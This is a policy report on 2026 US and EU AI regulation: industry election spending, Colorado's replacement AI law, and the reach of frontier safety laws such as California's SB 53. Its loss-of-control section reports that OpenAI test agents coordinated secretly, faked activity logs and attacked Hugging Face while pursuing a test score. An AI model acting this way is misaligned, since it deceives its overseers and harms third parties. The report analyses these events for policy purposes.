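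After that race, both sides became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was about $4.8 million, for a Republican in South Carolina who lost after her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost in Colorado's 8th District. But it also backed a losing Republican in Alabama.

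A group's record of wins and losses is weak evidence of what its money achieved. A group can get a high success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway, as White shows for the crypto industry. In a year when Democrats took both chambers, a group that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose most of them however much it spent.

The money may also influence legislators without changing any election. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the groups were partly sending a signal to other politicians. A legislator who watched Bores face $8 million of attacks might decide not to sponsor a frontier safety bill, and no record would show that decision. There is little sign of this in Congress so far, as members introduced or revised three strong frontier bills within weeks of the November elections.

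Spending on this scale can also make an issue harder to settle without public attention. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the industry's fundraising made AI more visible to voters. If companies have the most influence when voters are not paying attention, a $100 million campaign fund could reduce their influence.

### How Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado shows better than any election what organised pressure can do to a law after it passes. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 205, addressed algorithmic discrimination, where software treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex. It covered AI used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing.

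Experts had an unusually large part in designing Colorado's AI Act. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Robert Rodriguez, belonged to a multistate group of lawmakers who met seven times to hear from AI specialists, according to Byte Back (2024). He then coordinated his draft with James Maroney, a Connecticut senator working on a similar bill. The Future of Privacy Forum organised the group but did not set its agenda.

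Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations" in May 2024 and urged the industry to help change it before it took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). A week later, a coalition of business groups wrote to him that legislators had ignored the overwhelming majority of their concerns (AFSA, *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis*, 2024). Polis, Rodriguez and the state's attorney general soon promised to revise the act.

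It took them two years. Negotiations failed in the regular session of 2025, and Polis added the subject to a special session that August, called mainly to fix the state budget. The Colorado Sun (2025) describes intense lobbying by technology companies. Unions and consumer groups supported a bill that would have moved some duties from the users of AI to its developers, while the technology industry and schools wanted a delay. Rodriguez had to change a committee's membership to get his bill through it. In the end legislators agreed only to postpone the act from February to June 2026.

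A working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders produced a compromise on 17 March 2026. On 9 April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the original act, arguing that it violated the company's right to free speech. The federal Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, claiming that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 27 April a court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 189, four days later and passed it in less than two weeks, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May.

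The replacement law gives people more rights after a decision but does less to prevent a bad one. Suppose a landlord's software rejects a tenant. Under the 2024 act, the developer and the landlord would both have had to take reasonable care to protect her from discrimination, and the landlord would also have had to assess the system's effects. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the risk and impact assessments among the other requirements removed.

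From January 2027, the landlord must tell her that he uses such software and explain its role within 30 days of rejecting her. She can correct false information and ask a person to reconsider (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). But she has no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

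Companies clearly gained from the change, but the outcome was not one-sided. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026). The state's technology trade association and a coalition of unions and consumer groups both welcomed the new law, which the coalition called "a good first step".

Federal pressure was probably less important than it appears from the dates. President Trump criticised Colorado's law in his December 2025 order against state AI rules, which may have made legislators keener to reach a deal. But Polis and the industry had wanted a weaker law since 2024, and the working group finished its framework before xAI sued. The lawsuit may explain why legislators moved so fast in May, though they also faced a June deadline.

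Ordinary voters played little part in this history. Widespread concern about biased AI decisions did not save the act. As with European hiring rules, few of the people it would have protected could have known that software had harmed them. Experts could write a detailed law and get it passed while few people were paying attention, but they lost influence once companies had to prepare to comply.

### What state committees wrote about AI

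Many states asked a committee to study AI before they legislated. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 reports that such committees had published. They separately scored how much each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine subjects, such as health and education, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a brief mention and 2 for a substantial discussion.

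Benefits scored higher than risks on every subject. On government services, for instance, benefits received 30 of a possible 36 points and risks received 21. On agriculture, no committee mentioned any risk.

The researchers then checked which of 24 risks from an academic catalogue appeared in the reports. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports and 63% of the academic documents. Only about three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the academic documents. None of the reports discussed the risk that an AI system might pursue its own goals in conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the academic documents.

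Reports that emphasised AI's benefits did not reflect the balance of public opinion. One reason may be who advised the committees. Industry, government and universities seem to have had the largest role in most states. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the academic documents were specifically about risk. Several committees also had to decide how their own state government should use AI, and most reported in 2023 or 2024, well before the incidents of 2026.

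California and Illinois, both among the 18 states, later enacted frontier safety laws even though their reports had not discussed misaligned AI. The idea must have reached legislators another way. In California, it came through Newsom's expert working group and the advocacy groups behind SB 1047.

### The best explanation for each outcome

The table gives the main cause of each outcome and how much confidence the evidence supports. Most outcomes had several causes.

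| Outcome | Best explanation | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local votes against data centres | Public opinion | High | Voters had many reasons besides distrust of AI |
| State chatbot laws and the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Public opinion | Moderate | Victims' families and children's groups were well organised |
| Veto of SB 1047 and rewriting of New York's RAISE Act | Organised interests | Moderate | The governors may have found the objections convincing |
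| Removal of audits from SB 53 | Organised interests | Fairly high | Newsom's veto had already made the sponsor cautious |
| Delay and replacement of Colorado's AI Act | Organised interests | High for the delay, moderate for the replacement | The lawsuit and the White House added pressure |
| Gutting of Tennessee's frontier bill | Federal pressure | Fairly high | Legislators may have had other objections |
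| Risks covered by the state frontier laws and the EU's Code of Practice | Expert advocates | High | Companies also commented on the drafts |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | Expert advocates | Moderate | OpenAI's support may have been decisive |
| Stronger frontier bills in Congress in late 2026 | Expert advocates and public opinion | Low | The incidents and the elections came at almost the same time |

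Public opinion explains which subjects legislatures took up better than it explains what the laws require. Research on salience would roughly predict this. A voter can easily tell whether her senator voted to protect children from chatbots, but she is unlikely to notice that a committee removed an outside audit requirement from a frontier AI bill.

The table probably understates the influence of both companies and public opinion, because some of it leaves no record. Britain's ministers rejected a frontier AI law partly because they feared American companies might withhold their models, and a company can benefit from that fear without lobbying anyone. When the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a block on state AI laws, senators may have been thinking of voters who had never contacted them.

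Distrust of AI companies can help a frontier safety bill pass, but it helps the bill's sponsors much less in keeping the provisions that companies most dislike. That could change if the public keeps paying more attention to AI and advocates can make the lack of an audit as easy to understand as the lack of a seat belt.

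## Whether the laws reach the risks alignment researchers rank highest

Frontier safety laws cover the risks that alignment researchers write about most. California's SB 53 names loss of control and models that deceive their developers, and the EU's Code of Practice lists misalignment as a possible source of loss of control. But the American laws mostly require a company to write a plan, follow it and report certain failures. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company in 2026, a California official said the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

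No survey has reliably ranked alignment researchers' fears, but judging by their published work, misalignment and loss of control are almost certainly near the top. The table adds four of the five risks that specialists rated most severe in a survey by Saeri and colleagues.

| Risk | Main duties in force or due by 2028 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and loss of control | Safety frameworks, reports of some incidents, confidential summaries of risks from internal use in California, EU duties to assess and reduce the risk | American laws set no minimum standard, and California does not require a report of every escape |
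| Dangerous capabilities | Safety frameworks, published risk assessments, yearly audits in Illinois | In the United States, companies choose the tests and decide what result is acceptable |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | The same duties, plus the EU's power to withdraw a model | No state frontier law lets officials block a release |
| Racing between developers | Indirect pressure from published commitments | No limits on the pace of development |
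| Concentrated power | General competition and constitutional law | No frontier safety duty aimed at this risk |

### Loss of control and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and that they were in effect trying to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could secretly message one another, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

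This looks like misalignment as well as loss of control. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could hack, but the agents pursued a high score by means it had not intended. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. California's *SB 53* requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and the attack injured nobody. They must also report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ...". This applies only if the deception occurs "outside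 of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The faked logs might seem to fit the wording on deception. The agents were being tested on hacking, not honesty, so the exemption for evaluations does not obviously apply. But OpenAI could argue that faking logs to win a test did not make a disaster with more than 50 casualties materially more likely. An alignment researcher might reply that a model able to fool its monitors about a test can probably fool them about something worse. The legislature left the developer to judge, at least initially, whether the risk had materially increased.

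A broader reporting duty might have helped. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack. If the law had required a report then, officials could have questioned the company or warned others. But their agency mostly plans for fires and earthquakes, so it is far from certain that they would have understood the report.

The attack came from models that OpenAI had not released, and SB 53 covers some work on unreleased models. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they secure these models and govern internal use, according to the National Law Review. They also submit confidential summaries of risks from internal use to the state through a channel run by Cal OES, the emergency services office. These duties make a company consider the danger before release, but no official can order it to stop using a model internally.

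The EU's rules are broader as written. But according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian health portal breach. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what counts as a reportable incident may be part of the reason. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes governments as roughly agreeing on frontier AI but disagreeing over definitions and scope.

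A stricter law would face a technical problem too if it required every developer to prove that its model is aligned, because nobody has a test that would settle the question. A model can behave well in training and badly elsewhere. Legislators could more easily require precautions that work even if a model is misaligned, such as cutting off its internet access or having people check its activity. No American frontier law requires anything better than what many developers already do. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or restrain them with written instructions.

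### Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks

The laws fit these dangers better, because developers already test for them. Suppose a company voluntarily promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. If tests show that its new model could do this, the company must add the safeguards, because SB 53 obliges it to follow its own framework. If it publishes a false account of the results, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

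John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His argument is persuasive for test methods, which go out of date quickly, but less so for the level of risk a company may accept, which has no technical reason to change with each new model. SB 53 lets companies set that level and raise it later, as long as they publish the change.

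Illinois will add yearly audits in 2028, but developers will choose their auditors. ARI, the advocacy group that organised September's letter to the Senate, wants the federal government to assign some auditors. An auditor who does not depend on a developer for next year's contract has less reason to overlook a poor result. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that officials examine developers directly and accredit private verifiers to help.

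ARI would also require companies to disclose each quarter how far they have automated their own AI research. Saeri and colleagues list AI development among the dangerous capabilities, alongside deception and self-proliferation, because a system that could improve its successor might speed up everything else. If, to use invented numbers, automation doubled the capability of a company's models every three months, the models would be sixteen times as capable at each yearly audit as at the last one, whereas regulators reading quarterly reports could see each doubling.

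In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise say that California must respond to AI that fully automates AI research. They want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns of serious incidents.

For cyberattacks, the main difficulty is the size of SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold. A thousand break-ins that each cost $2 million would do $2 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold unless a court treated them as one incident. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is reasonable for incidents like a stolen laptop, but harder to defend when the company's own model carries out the attack.

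The EU can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, though withdrawal achieves little once people have downloaded copies. No American frontier law gives officials a similar power, and bills that would are still pending in Congress. Federal officials have still delayed some releases on national-security grounds. The Center for American Progress wants any such restriction to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps congressional overrides. Without these safeguards, officials could block a safe product because of a political quarrel, and the public could not tell whether they had allowed a dangerous one.

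### Racing between developers

Saeri and colleagues define this risk as competition that makes companies or states more likely to release unsafe systems. None of the frontier laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. The laws may ease this competition a little by making rivals publish and keep their safety commitments, so a company that tests properly falls less far behind.

The fines under California's SB 53 are too small to add much deterrence. A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the law's threshold for a "large" developer, earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than a day's revenue. If the developer could release a model two months early by skipping a promised test, and the model raised revenue by 10% during those months, it would gain about $8.3 million. California's fine would not outweigh that gain, although the scandal might.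 The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size, €15 million, would outweigh it if the company expected to be caught.

Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the three state laws, seem to recognise the gap. In early September, they asked the leading AI companies to agree to a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They would have had little need for a voluntary pact if their own laws could slow the race. Rivals that agreed to slow down together might also face antitrust claims, so legislators could help by clarifying which agreements are lawful.

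Steven Koonin doubts that governments can do much more. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) argues that regulating AI use within a country is broadly feasible, but that the global structure of AI development weakens the usual tools when governments apply them to frontier research. A company could easily avoid a limit set by one state, but a rule covering the whole American market would be much harder to avoid. Foreign competition is also a weak objection to modest duties such as reporting a model's escape.

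### Concentrated power

The laws do least about concentrated power. Frontier AI statutes define catastrophe by casualties, damage and particular ways of causing them. A president or company executive could use AI agents to take control of a government without meeting that definition. Constitutional, electoral and competition law would still apply, but lawmakers wrote them assuming that anyone seizing power would need many people's cooperation.

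Whistleblowers are one remaining safeguard. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system, give employees who file reports monthly updates, and send directors quarterly summaries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An engineer could use the system to report that a colleague had secretly trained a model to obey one executive. But it would help little if the directors were part of the plan, or if the company had replaced most of its engineers with AI.

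Some remedies for other risks could make this one worse. An official who can block any frontier model could use that power to protect the public from a misaligned system, or to reward friendly companies and punish the rest. Alignment researchers who want officials to have this power therefore have good reason to want judicial review as well. People who distrust government might accept the power more readily if courts could review its use, although no one has surveyed them about this.

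### What about 1,000 governance documents cover

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have looked for gaps across a much larger set of documents. CSET explains that they ran a pilot comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. They then used the model they selected, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950 laws, standards and other texts by the risks each one covered. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) announced an update that extended this to more than 1,000 documents, collected by 23 March 2026.

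| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI systems interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human work |
| Loss of privacy | Centralised power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Misalignment is in neither group. The neglect of centralised power and environmental harm is more striking, because Saeri and colleagues' specialists gave each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical steps to reduce the risk. Risks from interacting systems also look more urgent now than when the researchers collected the documents, since the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together.

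The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to mark documents as covering a risk just because they contain language about governance. This could inflate the count for governance failure in particular. It probably weakens the findings of neglect less, because overstating coverage makes risks look less neglected. But the test covered only six documents, and a systematic validation was still under way.

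The collection is also mostly American and mostly federal, and it includes many proposals that never became law, so it shows what officials wrote about more than what companies must do. A resolution counts as much as a binding statute. Because the collection covers documents that deal directly with AI technology, it may leave out many of the laws on data centres' use of water and electricity, which would make environmental harm look more neglected than it is.

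### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within weeks, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under it, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

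Her uncertainty partly reflects how the law works. Nobody outside government can count the incident reports, because they are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025). Officials may share reports with legislators and federal agencies, but the California Legislature told them to first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a flaw could help an attacker, but it leaves voters who distrust both the companies and the state with no way to check either.

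The Hugging Face attack also showed how little investigators could learn without legal powers. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published the fullest outside account, but OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but the evidence in this case came from the victim, OpenAI's own disclosures and researchers OpenAI had invited in. One of Ziosi's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic, so their report is not an impartial assessment of the law.

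California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and served it with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own policies and withheld information from his investigators.

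The first page of Bonta's complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that a judge can use those laws to order a company to change its behaviour, while SB 53 relies on fines. The unfair competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still matter to the case. Bonta has not yet proved anything, but if he wins, the general law on unfair competition will have done more to control a frontier developer than SB 53, which was written for that purpose.

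The attack has at least created pressure to amend SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it. On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Wiener believes that SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. He is hardly neutral, but that bill did treat some escapes as reportable even if nobody was hurt, and California may now spend years returning to its rules.

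### Do visible-harm laws crowd out frontier safety?

The clearest evidence of crowding out would be a frontier bill that failed because legislators had spent their time on chatbots or deepfakes. Senator Cruz's cancelled markup is the closest example. Counts of laws are much weaker evidence. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* found 276 enacted state bills connected with AI, but some of these are budgets that happen to fund AI research, and they take no hearing time from a frontier bill.

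Chatbot legislation is probably not the main obstacle to frontier safety laws. By July 2026, about 34 states had no companion chatbot law, and at most one of them, Illinois, had a frontier safety law. If chatbot bills were the main obstacle, more of those states should have passed frontier laws. Chatbot bills might still compete for time in a legislature that meets for three months a year, and most states that passed a chatbot law in 2026 did not pass a frontier law. California and New York passed both kinds in 2025, but they have large, well-staffed legislatures that may have had time for both.

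Both of the 2025 campaigns against a federal block on state AI laws also raised concerns about children. "We can't block states from making laws that protect their children," Senator Blackburn said during the first, as quoted in the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. In the second, 36 attorneys general from both parties stressed the risks to children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The campaigns' success left states free to pass and enforce frontier AI laws, though neither campaign was about misaligned AI.

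Some legislators now deliberately combine child safety rules with duties on frontier models. R Street, which opposes both kinds of rule, complains that states are doing this to get around President Trump's order. If so, the order's exception for child safety, which seemed to favour laws against visible harms, has also given frontier bills some protection. But legislators who need a deal can keep the popular child safety rules and drop the frontier duties.

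Advocacy groups have moved in the same direction. In November, the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, joined the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out their case, starting with the July attack and going on to bioweapons and AI that improves itself. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge may well refuse such a broad order, but a group that campaigns for children still chose to spend its money on catastrophic risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one cause takes support away from the other.

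The chatbot audits California adopted in September could help address loss of control by getting companies used to keeping safety records and letting outsiders inspect their work. But an auditor can learn a lot about a chatbot's effect on children by talking to the finished product, while someone looking for loss of control needs access to unreleased models and the logs of their tests. The chatbot law would not have given an auditor access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

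The evidence from the states therefore slightly favours the view that other AI laws build towards frontier laws rather than crowd them out. In Congress, where one committee chair can postpone any bill, a child safety bill could still keep a frontier bill off the agenda for months.

### Could data centre limits slow AI down?

Data centre moratoria are the visible-harm laws most likely to affect the pace of AI, because frontier models need so much computing power. Suppose the computing power available to developers would normally double in a year, and moratoria blocked a fifth of the new capacity. Developers would end the year with 1.8 times what they started with, about two months behind where they would otherwise have been.

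The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers can usually build the blocked data centres elsewhere. Campaigners have mostly not presented the moratoria as a way to slow AI. The AI Now Institute, for example, wants Congress to leave decisions about data centres to state and local governments so they can protect residents.

Two months would be valuable to alignment researchers only if developers spent them on safety, which no moratorium requires. A shortage of computing power might lead companies to cut safety tests, which need the same chips as training and serving paying customers. It would also favour companies that had already built large data centres over newer rivals, adding to the concentration of power, which the laws do not otherwise address.
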